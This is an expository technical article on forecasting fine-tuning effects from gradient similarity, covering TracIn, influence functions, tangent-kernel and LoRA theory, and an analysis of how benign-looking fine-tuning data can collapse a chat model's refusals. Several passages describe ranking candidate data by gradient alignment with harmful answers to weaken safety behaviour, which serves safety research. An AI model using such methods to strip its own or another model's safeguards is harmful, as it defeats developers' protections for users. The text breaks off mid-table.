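# Predicting the effects of fine-tuning from gradient similarity

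## The forecast and the calculation behind it

Gradient similarity is a method for predicting, before fine-tuning a model, how the training will change it. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. For example, a firm might train a general-purpose language model on a few thousand of its customer conversations. Each training example shifts the model's internal numbers slightly in some direction. The method compares the shift that a candidate example would cause with the shift that would strengthen a behaviour of interest. Training on the example should strengthen the behaviour if the two shifts point in similar directions, and weaken it if they point in opposite directions.

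Researchers have used the comparison mainly in two ways. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used it to select data from a large pool of instructions and answers to teach a model a chosen skill. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used it to find harmless-looking examples that weaken a chat model's refusals of harmful requests. Both uses rely on the same line of calculus, which is generally exact only for an infinitely small amount of training. How well it works for larger amounts is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what is being predicted.

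### From a training step to a forecast

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which form a vector $\theta$. Llama-2-7B, for example, has about seven billion of them. A training example $z$ consists of a prompt and a desired answer. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) in the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. It is zero if every token has probability one, and it grows as the answer becomes less probable.

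The gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ is a vector with one entry per parameter: the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters against it. In plain stochastic gradient descent, one step on $z$ is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate.

Now take a target example $z'$, which need not appear in the training data at all. It might pair a harmful request with an answer that complies. The step on $z$ moves the parameters and so changes the loss on $z'$ too. A Taylor expansion gives the size of the change:

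$$\ell(z';\theta_{t+1}) = \ell(z';\theta_t) + \nabla\ell(z';\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t) + O(\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|^2).$$

Put the gradient step in place of $\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t$, drop the last term, and what remains is

$$\ell(z';\theta_{t+1}) - \ell(z';\theta_t) \approx -\eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t).$$

The first-order forecast uses the gradients of the loss on a candidate example and on the target, computed at the same parameters, and requires no training. If their dot product is positive, training on the candidate is predicted to lower the loss on the target, and if it is negative, to raise it. The target is usually a handful of reference examples, called the anchor set. Because the dot product is linear, you can average their gradients once and compare every candidate's gradient with the average.

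Real training differs from this derivation in two ways. First, models train on batches, so each step follows the average gradient of many examples. To first order, each of the $b$ examples in a batch contributes its own dot product divided by $b$ to the forecast, which does not change how candidates rank. Second, most fine-tuning uses Adam, which rescales every entry of the step by running averages of past gradients, so the step no longer points along the example's own gradient. The expansion still works if one replaces $\nabla\ell(z)$ with the step Adam would take, as Xia and colleagues do, but the forecast for one example then depends on which examples came before it.

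### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020, usually cited in later work as Pruthi and others) extends the forecast from a single step to a whole training run. It first defines the idealised influence of a training example $z$ on $z'$ as the sum of the falls in the loss on $z'$ over every step that used $z$. The influences of all training examples then add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on $z'$ between the start and the end of training. The paper's method, TracIn, replaces each fall with its first-order forecast. Training examples with a positive score are called proponents, and those with a negative score are called opponents.

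Computing it literally would mean replaying the run step by step. The workable version, TracInCP, uses only the copies of the model saved along the way:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z'),$$

with $\theta_{t_1},\dots,\theta_{t_k}$ the checkpoints and $\eta_i$ the learning rate in the stretch before checkpoint $i$. The formula assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. So it stacks a second approximation (the gradient at a nearby checkpoint stands in for the gradient at the step itself) on top of the Taylor one. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey from 2022, also points out that the idealised version supposes batches of one example and no momentum, which nobody uses at scale.

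Garima and colleagues tested the Taylor step alone on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. For 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each update had a correlation of 0.978. That is a good result for single steps of a small image model, but it doesn't show how accurate the forecast is over hundreds of steps in a language model. A checkpoint from the middle of the run reproduced the step-by-step scores better than the final one, because by the end the loss had flattened and the gradients were tiny. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which restates the method, still lists the reliance on a few selected checkpoints as a threat to its accuracy.

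### A worked example

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the candidate $z$ has gradient (3, 4) while the target $z'$ has gradient (4, 0). The dot product of the gradients is 3 × 4 + 4 × 0 = 12. With a step size of 0.001, the forecast change in the target loss is −0.001 × 12 = −0.012.

The true change also depends on curvature, meaning how fast the target's gradient changes as the parameters move. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, records it. Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, carry the expansion one term further, and for a single example their formula becomes

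$$\Delta\ell(z') \approx -\eta\,g_z\cdot g_{z'} + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\,g_z^{\top}H\,g_z,$$

where $g_z$ and $g_{z'}$ are the two gradients and $H$ belongs to the target loss. Let $H$ be diag(0, 200), so that the target loss is a straight slope along the first parameter and a steep valley along the second, with no higher terms. The formula is then exact. The step moves the parameters by (−0.003, −0.004), and the second coordinate adds ½ × 200 × 0.004² = 0.0016. The loss falls by 0.0104 instead of 0.012, so the forecast overstates the fall by about 15 per cent.

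With a step of 0.01 the forecast is −0.12. The curvature term is now ½ × 200 × 0.04² = 0.16, so the real change is +0.04. Training on the example makes the target loss worse, and the forecast has the wrong sign. Making the step ten times larger made the forecast ten times larger and the curvature term a hundred times larger. The real change switches from a decrease to an increase at a step of 0.0075. The harm comes entirely from the second parameter, where the target's gradient is zero, so the candidate's push of 4 adds nothing to the dot product.

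Curvature also means that the effects of training examples don't add up exactly. Two copies of $z$, each contributing a step of 0.001, have a combined forecast of −0.024, but the loss falls by 0.0176, less than twice the 0.0104 from one copy. Xia and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which scores a duplicate as highly as the original, as if the pair would help twice as much. These errors may not matter much for a single small step. Nikdan and colleagues found that the second-order term was negligible at their learning rates and left it out of the method they ran.

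### Dot product or cosine

A second candidate has gradient (0.6, 0). Its dot product with the target is 2.4, compared with 12 for the first candidate. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it compares only their directions. It is 12 / (5 × 4) = 0.6 for the first candidate and 2.4 / (0.6 × 4) = 1.0, the maximum, for the second. The cosine therefore reverses the ranking and puts the second candidate first.

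| Candidate gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Forecast, step 0.001 | Exact | Forecast, step 0.01 | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 12 | 0.6 | −0.012 | −0.0104 | −0.12 | +0.04 |
| (0.6, 0) | 2.4 | 1.0 | −0.0024 | −0.0024 | −0.024 | −0.024 |

The dot product forecasts the change in loss. The cosine measures how much an example helps per unit of distance moved, so it can rank candidates but cannot forecast that change. At the small step, the dot product picks the better candidate. At the large step, the cosine does, but only because the long gradient happens to overshoot along a steep direction. *Select or Project?* (2026) makes the usual argument for the cosine, that gradient lengths vary so much between examples that a few long ones can dominate the scores and hide how well the directions agree.

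In language models, the loss averages over tokens, so an example's gradient is an average of token gradients, which partly cancel. Longer answers therefore tend to have shorter gradients. Nikdan and colleagues saw this on all four datasets they examined, at successive checkpoints while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) reports that gradient length shrinks roughly as one over the logarithm of answer length. A raw dot product therefore favours short answers, regardless of content.

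Xia and colleagues measured how this affects data selection. They used Llama-2-7B to score candidates against three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects), TydiQA (questions about a passage, in several languages) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). Randomly selected examples averaged 105 tokens. Those selected by raw dot product averaged 11, 20 and 19 tokens for the three tests, and models trained on them scored 47.3, 52.3 and 37.4, about the same as with random selection (46.5, 52.7 and 38.9). Selecting by cosine raised the scores to 50.2, 56.2 and 41.5. They attribute the problem to scoring whole answers when only some of the tokens help, rather than to the first-order formula, and say that scoring token by token would take too much compute. A model trained only on very short answers also gets no practice at long ones, and a one-step forecast can't account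 for that.

Answer length still matters when examples are selected by cosine. The selections averaged 15 tokens for MMLU, where the answer is a letter, and 101 for BBH, where it includes a chain of reasoning. The similarity therefore seems to follow the form of the target's answers. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* by rewriting the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, so that task and format could vary independently. After a correction for noise, datasets from different benchmarks with the same class of answer format had a cosine near 0.4, while the same benchmark in two different classes of format had a cosine near zero. The pattern held across eight models from four families.

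Their test, on five English question-answering benchmarks, undermines the common reading of a high score as evidence that two examples draw on the same skill. It doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, because learning to answer with a single letter may well be the quickest way to lower the loss on a multiple-choice target.

### Lazy training, the tangent kernel and LoRA

Before fine-tuning there are no checkpoints to sum over, so the forecast uses only the starting model's gradients. This assumes that the gradients will hardly change during training. The assumption is met in what theorists call the lazy regime, where the parameters move so little that the linear approximation holds.

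The standard description of that regime is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). For a model with a single output $f(x;\theta)$, the kernel is the matrix with entries

$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta),$$

one for each pair of examples. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) restates their main result: as the layers of a feed-forward network become infinitely wide, the kernel under gradient descent settles to a limit that depends only on the number of layers and stays put for the whole of training. With a fixed kernel, the network trains like a model that is linear in its parameters, and gradients from the first step serve for the last.

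The kernel compares gradients of the model's output, though, and gradient similarity compares gradients of the loss. By the chain rule the two differ by a factor for each example:

$$\nabla\ell(z)\cdot\nabla\ell(z') = \ell'(z)\,\ell'(z')\,K(z,z'),$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Take a yes-or-no classifier with the usual logarithmic loss. If the model gives the right label probability $p$, the factor has size $1-p$. When training lifts $p$ from 0.5 to 0.95 on one of the two examples, the similarity drops to a tenth of its old value while $K$ has not moved at all. So loss gradients can change a good deal even in a model that is perfectly lazy, as Xia and colleagues note. They also explain why nobody simply checks whether instruction tuning is lazy. A language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary, around 32,000 of them, every partial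 answer counts as a separate input, and the full kernel is too large to compute.

To see how gradients drift during fine-tuning, Nikdan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples, saved the model every ten steps and compared the gradients of unseen examples across the saved copies. The gradients' directions could shift substantially in the early steps but then settled quickly. This supports using a warmup, a short preliminary training run that produces the checkpoints at which gradients are compared. A warmup helps, but it loses part of the method's original appeal because the forecast then requires some training.

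The other practical obstacle is the size of the gradients, which LoRA reduces. This fine-tuning method freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is a low-rank correction to it, so that $W$ becomes $W + BA$. In Xia and colleagues' set-up, the correction for Llama-2-7B had 135 million parameters, 1.95 per cent of the original model. The gradients shrink in proportion, and a random projection can compress each one to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving their dot products.

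### Three uses of one number

People compute this dot product to answer three questions, and success on one of them is weak evidence about the others.

Forecasting from the starting model is the most ambitious option in practice, because all the training is still to come. A recent test involves emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave far outside that task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes making a first-order prediction of changes in an output margin from the frozen starting weights, fine-tuning on each narrow dataset with three random seeds, and measuring the margin at six points through an epoch. For the insecure-code task, the correlation between prediction and outcome stayed between 0.785 and 0.800 throughout, and the slope was nearly the same at step 20 as at step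 375, as expected under lazy training. But the prediction for one task matched the changes under the other task, an educational control, nearly as well. The correlation therefore mostly reflected how easily each prompt's margin moves under any training, rather than the effect of a particular dataset.

Explaining a finished run looks backwards: given a model and an output, which training examples were responsible? TracIn began as a tool for this. Influence functions, an older technique from statistics, pose the question as a counterfactual about removing one example and retraining. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give the standard formula,

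$$\mathcal{I}(z,z') = -\nabla\ell(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z),$$

where $H$ is now the Hessian of the training loss at its minimum. Drop $H^{-1}$ and, up to sign, the plain dot product is left. The two approaches can disagree sharply about duplicates. Removing one of two identical examples changes almost nothing, so leave-one-out influence is close to zero for each, whereas TracIn credits both with the loss they helped to lower. Neither follows the consequences of a change through a long run exactly; for that one has to differentiate through every training step, as the method MAGIC does.

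Garima and colleagues offer a way to move from explanation to forecasting. One can score an example that was never in the training set as though the run had trained on it at each checkpoint, although other data produced those checkpoints. This makes data selection circular, because the ideal checkpoints for scoring depend on the data one has yet to choose.

Results from finished runs are mixed. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained small GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data and found that examples with high scores were relevant on average, though they did not always contain the property under study. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, mixed 20 harmful training examples with benign ones and tried to identify which ones best explained a harmful answer from the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B.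 The plain dot product of gradients ranked a harmful example first 95 per cent of the time with 20 benign examples, but only 0.1 per cent of the time with 230. A simple comparison of the model's internal representations still did so 97.7 per cent of the time with 230. The dot product's failure concerns gradients taken after fine-tuning, when they are small and noisy, so it is weaker evidence about gradients from the starting model.

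### Why loss is not behaviour

The forecast predicts the loss on particular reference answers, but someone worried about safety wants to know how often the model will comply with a harmful request. He et al. concede that selecting data to lower the loss on harmful answers may not correspond to raising the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing.

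One reason is that the loss on each token of the reference answer is computed with all the earlier tokens already in place. Suppose a harmful reference answer has 100 tokens. The model gives the opening token a probability of 0.01, because it nearly always opens with a refusal, and the other 99 tokens have a loss of 1.0 each. The average loss is about 1.04. If fine-tuning lowers the loss on the later tokens to 0.8 and leaves the opening token unchanged, the average falls by 0.2, but the model refuses just as often as before. If fine-tuning instead raises only the opening token's probability, to 0.6, the average falls by just 0.04, but the model now starts the harmful answer more often than not.

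The same gap is milder for ordinary skills. Xia and colleagues tracked loss and accuracy on their target tasks while fine-tuning three models. Lower loss did not always bring higher accuracy, particularly on tasks that call for long answers.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on harmful, benign and mixed data, then used a trained classifier to measure the attack success rate on harmful prompts from AdvBench. Benign and harmful training moved the parameters the same average distance, 0.13, but benign training changed the attack success rate by 0.24 percentage points and harmful training by 90.71. The model trained on mixed data was equally far, 0.16, from the benign model and the harmful one, yet it behaved almost exactly like the harmful one. They conclude that influence methods rest on the wrong quantity. That is too strong for the dot product, which depends on the direction of a movement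 as well as its size. Two movements of equal length can have very different components along the one direction that governs refusal. Their results do show that the danger of a dataset can't be judged from how far it moves the model.

The Taylor expansion works for any target quantity that has a gradient, not only the loss on a full answer. He and colleagues computed the loss over only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually determine whether the model is refusing. The difference in log-probability between a compliant opening and a refusing one would be an even closer measure of whether the model complies. The attack success rate itself can't be the target because it counts yes-or-no verdicts from a judge and so has no gradient.

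## Theory of when the linear approximation holds and fails

The guarantee that the neural tangent kernel stays fixed applies to infinitely wide networks with random starting weights. It does not automatically apply to fine-tuning a language model, which has finite width and starts from pre-trained weights. Gradients change a great deal during pre-training.

### Kernel behaviour in a pre-trained model

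Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, gave the first theory of the problem for language models. They say that training shows kernel behaviour if it has two properties. Linearization means that each step changes the model's output by about as much as the first-order Taylor expansion predicts. Fixed features means that the gradient of the output stays close to what it was before training. With both in place, a step on the training input $x_t$ changes the output on any other input $x$ by

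$$f(x;\theta_t) - f(x;\theta_{t-1}) \approx -\eta\,\chi_t\,K(x,x_t),$$

where $K$ is the kernel of the starting model and $\chi_t$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on $x_t$. The size of $\chi$ reflects how wrong the model still is. The two properties can come apart: Garima and colleagues' test of single updates checked linearization but not fixed features.

They call a task natural if $\chi$ tends to zero on every example as the pre-trained model gets wider, which means that a wide enough model would solve the task without fine-tuning. Their main theorem is that fine-tuning on a natural task shows kernel behaviour in the limit of infinite width, under some technical conditions on the network.

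The linear approximation is more accurate when $\chi$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output, is small. Suppose a model has two parameters and output $f = wu$, with $w = u = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.4. One step multiplies each parameter by $1 - 0.4\chi$, so the output changes by $-0.8\chi + 0.16\chi^2$. The linear approximation keeps only the first term. With $\chi = 1$, it predicts a change of −0.8, and the real change is −0.64. With $\chi = 0.1$, it predicts −0.08, and the real change is −0.0784, so the error falls from 20 per cent of the prediction to 2 per cent. Malladi and colleagues work through the same effect in a three-layer linear network. During pre-training, $\chi$ is large enough for the squared term to matter, but the term becomes small when the model is already nearly right.

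Prompting matters because it keeps $\chi$ small at the start of fine-tuning. The older way to fine-tune a classifier adds an untrained output layer to the model, so $\chi$ cannot vanish however wide the model is. Prompt-based fine-tuning turns the task into filling a blank. For example, the prompt adds "It was" after a review, and the model predicts "great" or "terrible", which is close to what it did in pre-training. By the same reasoning, forecasts for a chat model should be more accurate on ordinary instructions, where it already assigns high probability to the answers, than on answers it almost always refuses to give.

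The theory also covers the early part of training with Adam. If the learning rate is small, Adam's running averages hardly change over the first steps, and its update reduces to the sign of each gradient entry. The matching kernel is

$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla f(x')\big),$$

which is not symmetric: the training example contributes signs and the target contributes its full gradient. Taking signs can change which candidate looks better. In the worked example of the previous section, the dot product and the cosine ranked the candidates (3, 4) and (0.6, 0) in opposite orders against the target (4, 0). Under the sign rule both score 4, a tie. Malladi and colleagues note that concurrent work by Littwin and Yang found no kernel that describes Adam in general once training is past its early stage and the batches are large.

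### The tests on 14 tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested the theory on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in blanks in text. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label, with five random training sets for each. A predictor built only from the starting model's kernel came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the tasks. Eight tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour.

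One test of linearization was to compute what the first-order expansion around the original weights predicts at the fine-tuned weights. With 64 examples per label and Adam, how well the approximation held depended a lot on the task.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Linearized model | Fine-tuned model | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, two classes) | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 93% |
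| MR (sentiment, two classes) | 71.9 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 93% |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five classes) | 32.6 | 42.9 | 48.5 | 65% |
| QNLI (sentence pairs) | 51.2 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 40% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 48.1 | 55.1 | 67.9 | 35% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 49.8 | 56.9 | 76.9 | 26% |

With 16 examples per label, the linearized model scored 43.6 on MNLI, lower than the model's score before any training. Malladi and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the prompts. For neutral pairs in MNLI and SNLI, the template joins two sentences with "Maybe", which is often ungrammatical. For TREC, a question classification task, the prompt is only a colon.

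A comparison of prompts supports that explanation. On SST-2 with 16 examples per label, plain gradient descent reached 89.0% accuracy and the kernel predictor 88.3%. With the words "It was" removed from the prompt and only the blank left, fine-tuning still reached 88.1%, but the kernel predictor fell to 78.3%. With a new output layer and no prompt, fine-tuning reached 79.7% and the kernel predictor 62.3%. So good accuracy after fine-tuning does not show that the training was close to linear.

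The thresholds were lenient, and Malladi and colleagues say they chose them by hand. A task passed on linearization if the linearized model recovered half of the gain. It passed on fixed features if the kernel's entries moved by less than 2.0 on average, relative to their starting values. On the three two-class sentiment tasks, with 64 examples per label, the average shift was between 0.37 and 0.66. These entries are the output-gradient similarities, so a similarity could change by a third to two thirds of its starting value during training, even on tasks that passed easily.

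The evidence for the theorem's premise is also weak. A comparison of RoBERTa-base with RoBERTa-large on nine tasks tested whether $\chi$ shrinks with width. In the larger model, $\chi$ was lower on four tasks, the same on two and higher on three, and it was never below 0.25 in either model. RoBERTa-large is also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width. The theorem is therefore a plausible explanation for kernel behaviour in these models, but not an established one.

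Dayi and Chen (2024) argue in *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels* that the kernel approximation applies mainly to training on a few dozen examples. Results from larger training sets are mixed. As the training set grew from 64 to 512 examples per label, the gap between fine-tuning and the kernel predictor widened from 3.6 to 8.5 points on a paraphrase task but narrowed from 15.4 to 9.0 on TREC. The learning rate also matters. On AG News, a news topic classification task, the kernel predictor did well, but Adam worked best at a learning rate too high for kernel behaviour.

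### LoRA trains a product

Most of the selection work on large language models computes gradients through LoRA, which complicates the theory. In LoRA's correction $BA$ to a weight matrix $W$, the factor $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values. If $G$ is the gradient that full fine-tuning would use for $W$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_B = G A^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_A = B^{\top} G.$$

Because $B$ starts at zero, the gradient with respect to $A$ is zero at the first step. Gradient similarity at the starting point therefore compares only $GA^{\top}$, a random compression of each example's full gradient.

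Malladi and colleagues prove that the compression roughly preserves the kernel if the rank is at least $20c^4\log N/\epsilon^2$, where $N$ is the number of examples, $\epsilon$ the tolerated error and $c$ a bound on the squared length of the vectors involved. With $c = 1$, 100 examples and an error of 0.1, that is about 9,200, twelve times the hidden dimension of RoBERTa-base. They fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 8, and the kernel predictors with and without LoRA scored within three points of each other on six tasks with 64 examples per label. The bound is evidently far from tight, and it doesn't explain why a rank of 8 is enough.

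In their analysis $B$ stays at zero, so $A$ never trains. This is correct in the limit they study, where the weights hardly move. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, object that the analysis leaves out LoRA's defining feature, a correction that is the product of two trained matrices. They linearize the network in $W$ but keep the product, so the loss is still non-convex in $A$ and $B$.

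The effect shows up even with single numbers for the factors. Take $b = 0$ and $a = 1$, and let the loss fall by exactly one for every unit of the product $ba$, so that it is perfectly linear in the weight. Train with very small steps, and let $t$ be the learning rate times the number of steps. The starting gradient is −1 for $b$ and 0 for $a$, so the forecast fall in loss is $t$. But as soon as $b$ is positive, $a$ grows too, which speeds up $b$. The real fall is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sinh(2t)$:

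| $t$ | Forecast fall in loss | Real fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.588 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.813 |

All of the error here comes from the product of the two factors. The product is also a reason to use a warmup, separate from the early drift in gradients that Nikdan and colleagues measured. After a few steps $B$ is no longer zero, so a comparison of gradients covers both factors.

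Jang and colleagues prove a guarantee for LoRA, but it concerns where training ends. For a slightly perturbed loss, every local minimum is a global one if the rank $r$ satisfies $r(r+1)/2 > KN$, where $K$ is the number of outputs and $N$ is the number of examples. The condition requires a rank of at least 14 for a yes-or-no task with 100 examples, and about 25,000 for a language model with 32,000 possible tokens and 10,000 one-token examples.

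Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, place the linearized analysis in what they call the special regime, where the steepest curvature of the loss around its best solution is less than twice the shallowest. They expect most practical training to fall outside this regime. However, the regime is defined by the shape of the loss near the solution, so a run outside it could still be close to linear in its first few steps.

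Dayi and Chen construct a case where the linear approximation clearly fails. They use gradient descent to recover a rank-one change to the weights of a two-layer network with $k$ neurons. When the scale of the change is near zero, training is lazy, meaning the linear approximation holds. When the scale is about $\sqrt{k}$, the change is as large as the weights themselves and the approximation breaks down, but gradient descent still recovers the change efficiently. LoRA can therefore learn well even where predictions from the initial gradients would be badly wrong.

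### The Alignment Instability Condition

The theory so far concerns the size of the forecast's error. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is worse for safety, in which the forecast change is zero and all the damage comes from the higher-order terms that the linear approximation drops.

They define a safety skill, such as refusing harmful requests, by a reference distribution of prompts and ideal answers. The safety loss is the fall in the average log-probability of those answers. They assume that the starting model $\theta^*$ is optimal for every skill, so that it gives each answer exactly the probability that the reference distribution does. For a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$, the safety loss is then

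$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in each direction alters the model's output distribution.

Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data weakens refusals in practice, even though a random update should do little harm if $F$ is large in only a few directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions among seven billion parameters, a random update has about one seven-millionth of its squared length in them. Real updates therefore can't be random in this sense. Springer and colleagues explain this with three properties, together called the Alignment Instability Condition. Here $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and $P$ projects a vector onto the sensitive directions.

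- **Low-rank sensitivity.** $F$ has $d$ eigenvalues of at least $\lambda$, and the remaining ones add up to at most a small number $\epsilon$.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The fine-tuning gradient starts out with almost no component in the sensitive directions: $\|Pg\| \le \epsilon$.
- **Curvature coupling.** The gradient turns towards the sensitive directions as training proceeds: $\|F^{1/2}P\,(\nabla g)\,g\| \ge \gamma$.

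The vector $(\nabla g)\,g$ is an acceleration. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the parameters move with velocity $-g$. Differentiating that velocity along the path gives $(\nabla g)\,g$, and so

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3).$$

Initial orthogonality makes the first-order term in $t$ nearly zero in the sensitive directions. Curvature coupling keeps the second-order term nonzero there, so the drift is at least $\gamma t^2/2$, minus a small multiple of $\epsilon t$ and terms of order $t^3$. The safety loss is quadratic in the drift, so the $t^2$ term in the drift produces a $t^4$ term in the loss. This is the quartic law, which Springer and colleagues write as $\Omega(\lambda\gamma^2t^4)$. The factor $\lambda$ is redundant because their $\gamma$ already includes $F$.

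If the initial gradient has a nonzero component in the sensitive directions, the drift grows like $t$ and the safety loss like $t^2$. Quartic growth starts more gently than this quadratic growth, but it could look sudden to someone who tests the model only occasionally, because doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16.

### Where the quartic law can fail

Suppose a model has parameters $x$ and $y$, both zero at the start, and a fine-tuning loss of $-x - xy$. The gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so training initially changes only $x$. As $x$ grows, the gradient gains a $y$ component, and $y$ increases roughly as $t^2/2$, where $t$ is training time. Suppose also that the safety skill is to output a number from a normal distribution with variance 1/100 and a mean that depends on the parameters. If the mean is $y$, the safety loss is $50y^2$. If the mean is $y - x^2/2$, the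 safety loss is $50(y - x^2/2)^2$.

| $t$ | Drift in $y$ | Safety loss, mean $y$ | Safety loss, mean $y - x^2/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.001 | below 0.000001 |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.000002 |
| 0.4 | 0.081 | 0.329 | 0.0005 |

In the third column the loss grows about sixteenfold with each doubling of $t$, as the quartic law predicts. In the last column there is almost no damage. Both versions have the same Fisher matrix at the start, the same fine-tuning loss and the same drift, so both fully satisfy the Alignment Instability Condition. They differ in the safe region, which in the second version is a curved valley that bends along with the path.

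Springer and colleagues' proof of the quartic law has a gap because it approximates the safety loss by a quadratic with an error of order $\|\Delta\theta\|^3$. The parameters move a total distance of order $t$, so the error is of order $t^3$, which for small $t$ is larger than the $t^4$ term they want to bound. An appendix lets the sensitive directions rotate during training, but it subtracts a correction of order $t^2$, the same order as the drift, and leaves the cubic error in place. This objection does not affect the drift result, but the quartic law needs a further condition on how the safe region curves.

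Even with that repaired, the law gives only a lower bound for early training under gradient flow, not an estimate for a full run with Adam and large steps. If $\epsilon$ is nonzero, the bound is also uninformative at the very start of training, when the $\epsilon t$ term outweighs $\gamma t^2/2$.

Even a perfectly lazy model can meet this condition, so it may be less specific to nonlinear models than it sounds. Suppose that one training example pushes the model up along a refusal direction and another pushes it down by the same amount. The average gradient then has no component along that direction at the start. If the model learns the first example faster, that example's push weakens first and the second example's push becomes the stronger one. This happens because the loss gradients change, even though the output gradients stay fixed. Forecasting each example separately would show two strong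 and opposite effects that cancel in the dataset average.

### Why the safety loss is a poor reference

If the starting model is assumed to minimize the safety loss, the gradient of that loss is zero at that model. Its dot product with every candidate's gradient is then also zero, and the cosine is undefined. Springer and colleagues weaken this assumption in an appendix, requiring only that the safety loss be at least the quadratic form minus a cubic error. The gradient must still be zero, because otherwise a small step against it would push the safety loss below zero by an amount proportional to the step, which the weaker assumption also rules out.

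Real models are not exactly optimal, but the safety loss has little gradient once refusals are well trained. The average gradient over a handful of refusals sampled from the model itself would still be non-zero, because individual gradients cancel only over many samples. Ranking candidates by their dot product with that average would mostly reflect sampling noise. Squaring each refusal's dot product with the candidate's gradient $g$ before averaging avoids the cancellation, and the result estimates $g^{\top}Fg$, the curvature of the safety loss along $g$. But squaring discards the sign, so the result can't distinguish data that strengthens refusals from data that weakens them.

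The loss on harmful answers, which He and colleagues used, is a better reference. An aligned model gives such answers a low probability, so their loss is far from its minimum and has a large gradient. This loss can change much more than the safety loss that Springer and colleagues define. For example, if the probability that the model opens with a compliant answer rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the loss on the compliant opening falls by 0.69, while the safety loss rises by only 0.003.

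Changing the reference fixes only the problem of a zero target gradient. If the candidate's gradient has no component in the directions that govern refusal, its dot product with the harmful-answer gradient will also be near zero, to the extent that the harmful-answer gradient lies in those directions. Detecting the damage then requires second-order information or gradients from a later checkpoint. How many real datasets are like this has to be measured. Springer and colleagues' claim that first-order methods cannot detect the danger holds only for data whose gradient starts out orthogonal to those directions.

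### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues tested their geometric account with an Overlap Score. They took gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-labelled conversations, compressed them to 4,096 dimensions, and used them to estimate the Fisher matrix $F$ of each weight matrix. They then fine-tuned a model, compressed its weight change $\Delta W$ in the same way to get a vector $v$, and computed the score as $v^{\top}Fv$. A high score means that the weights moved far in sensitive directions.

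They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. For each result, Gemini-2.5-Flash rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The average ratings were:

| Dataset | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
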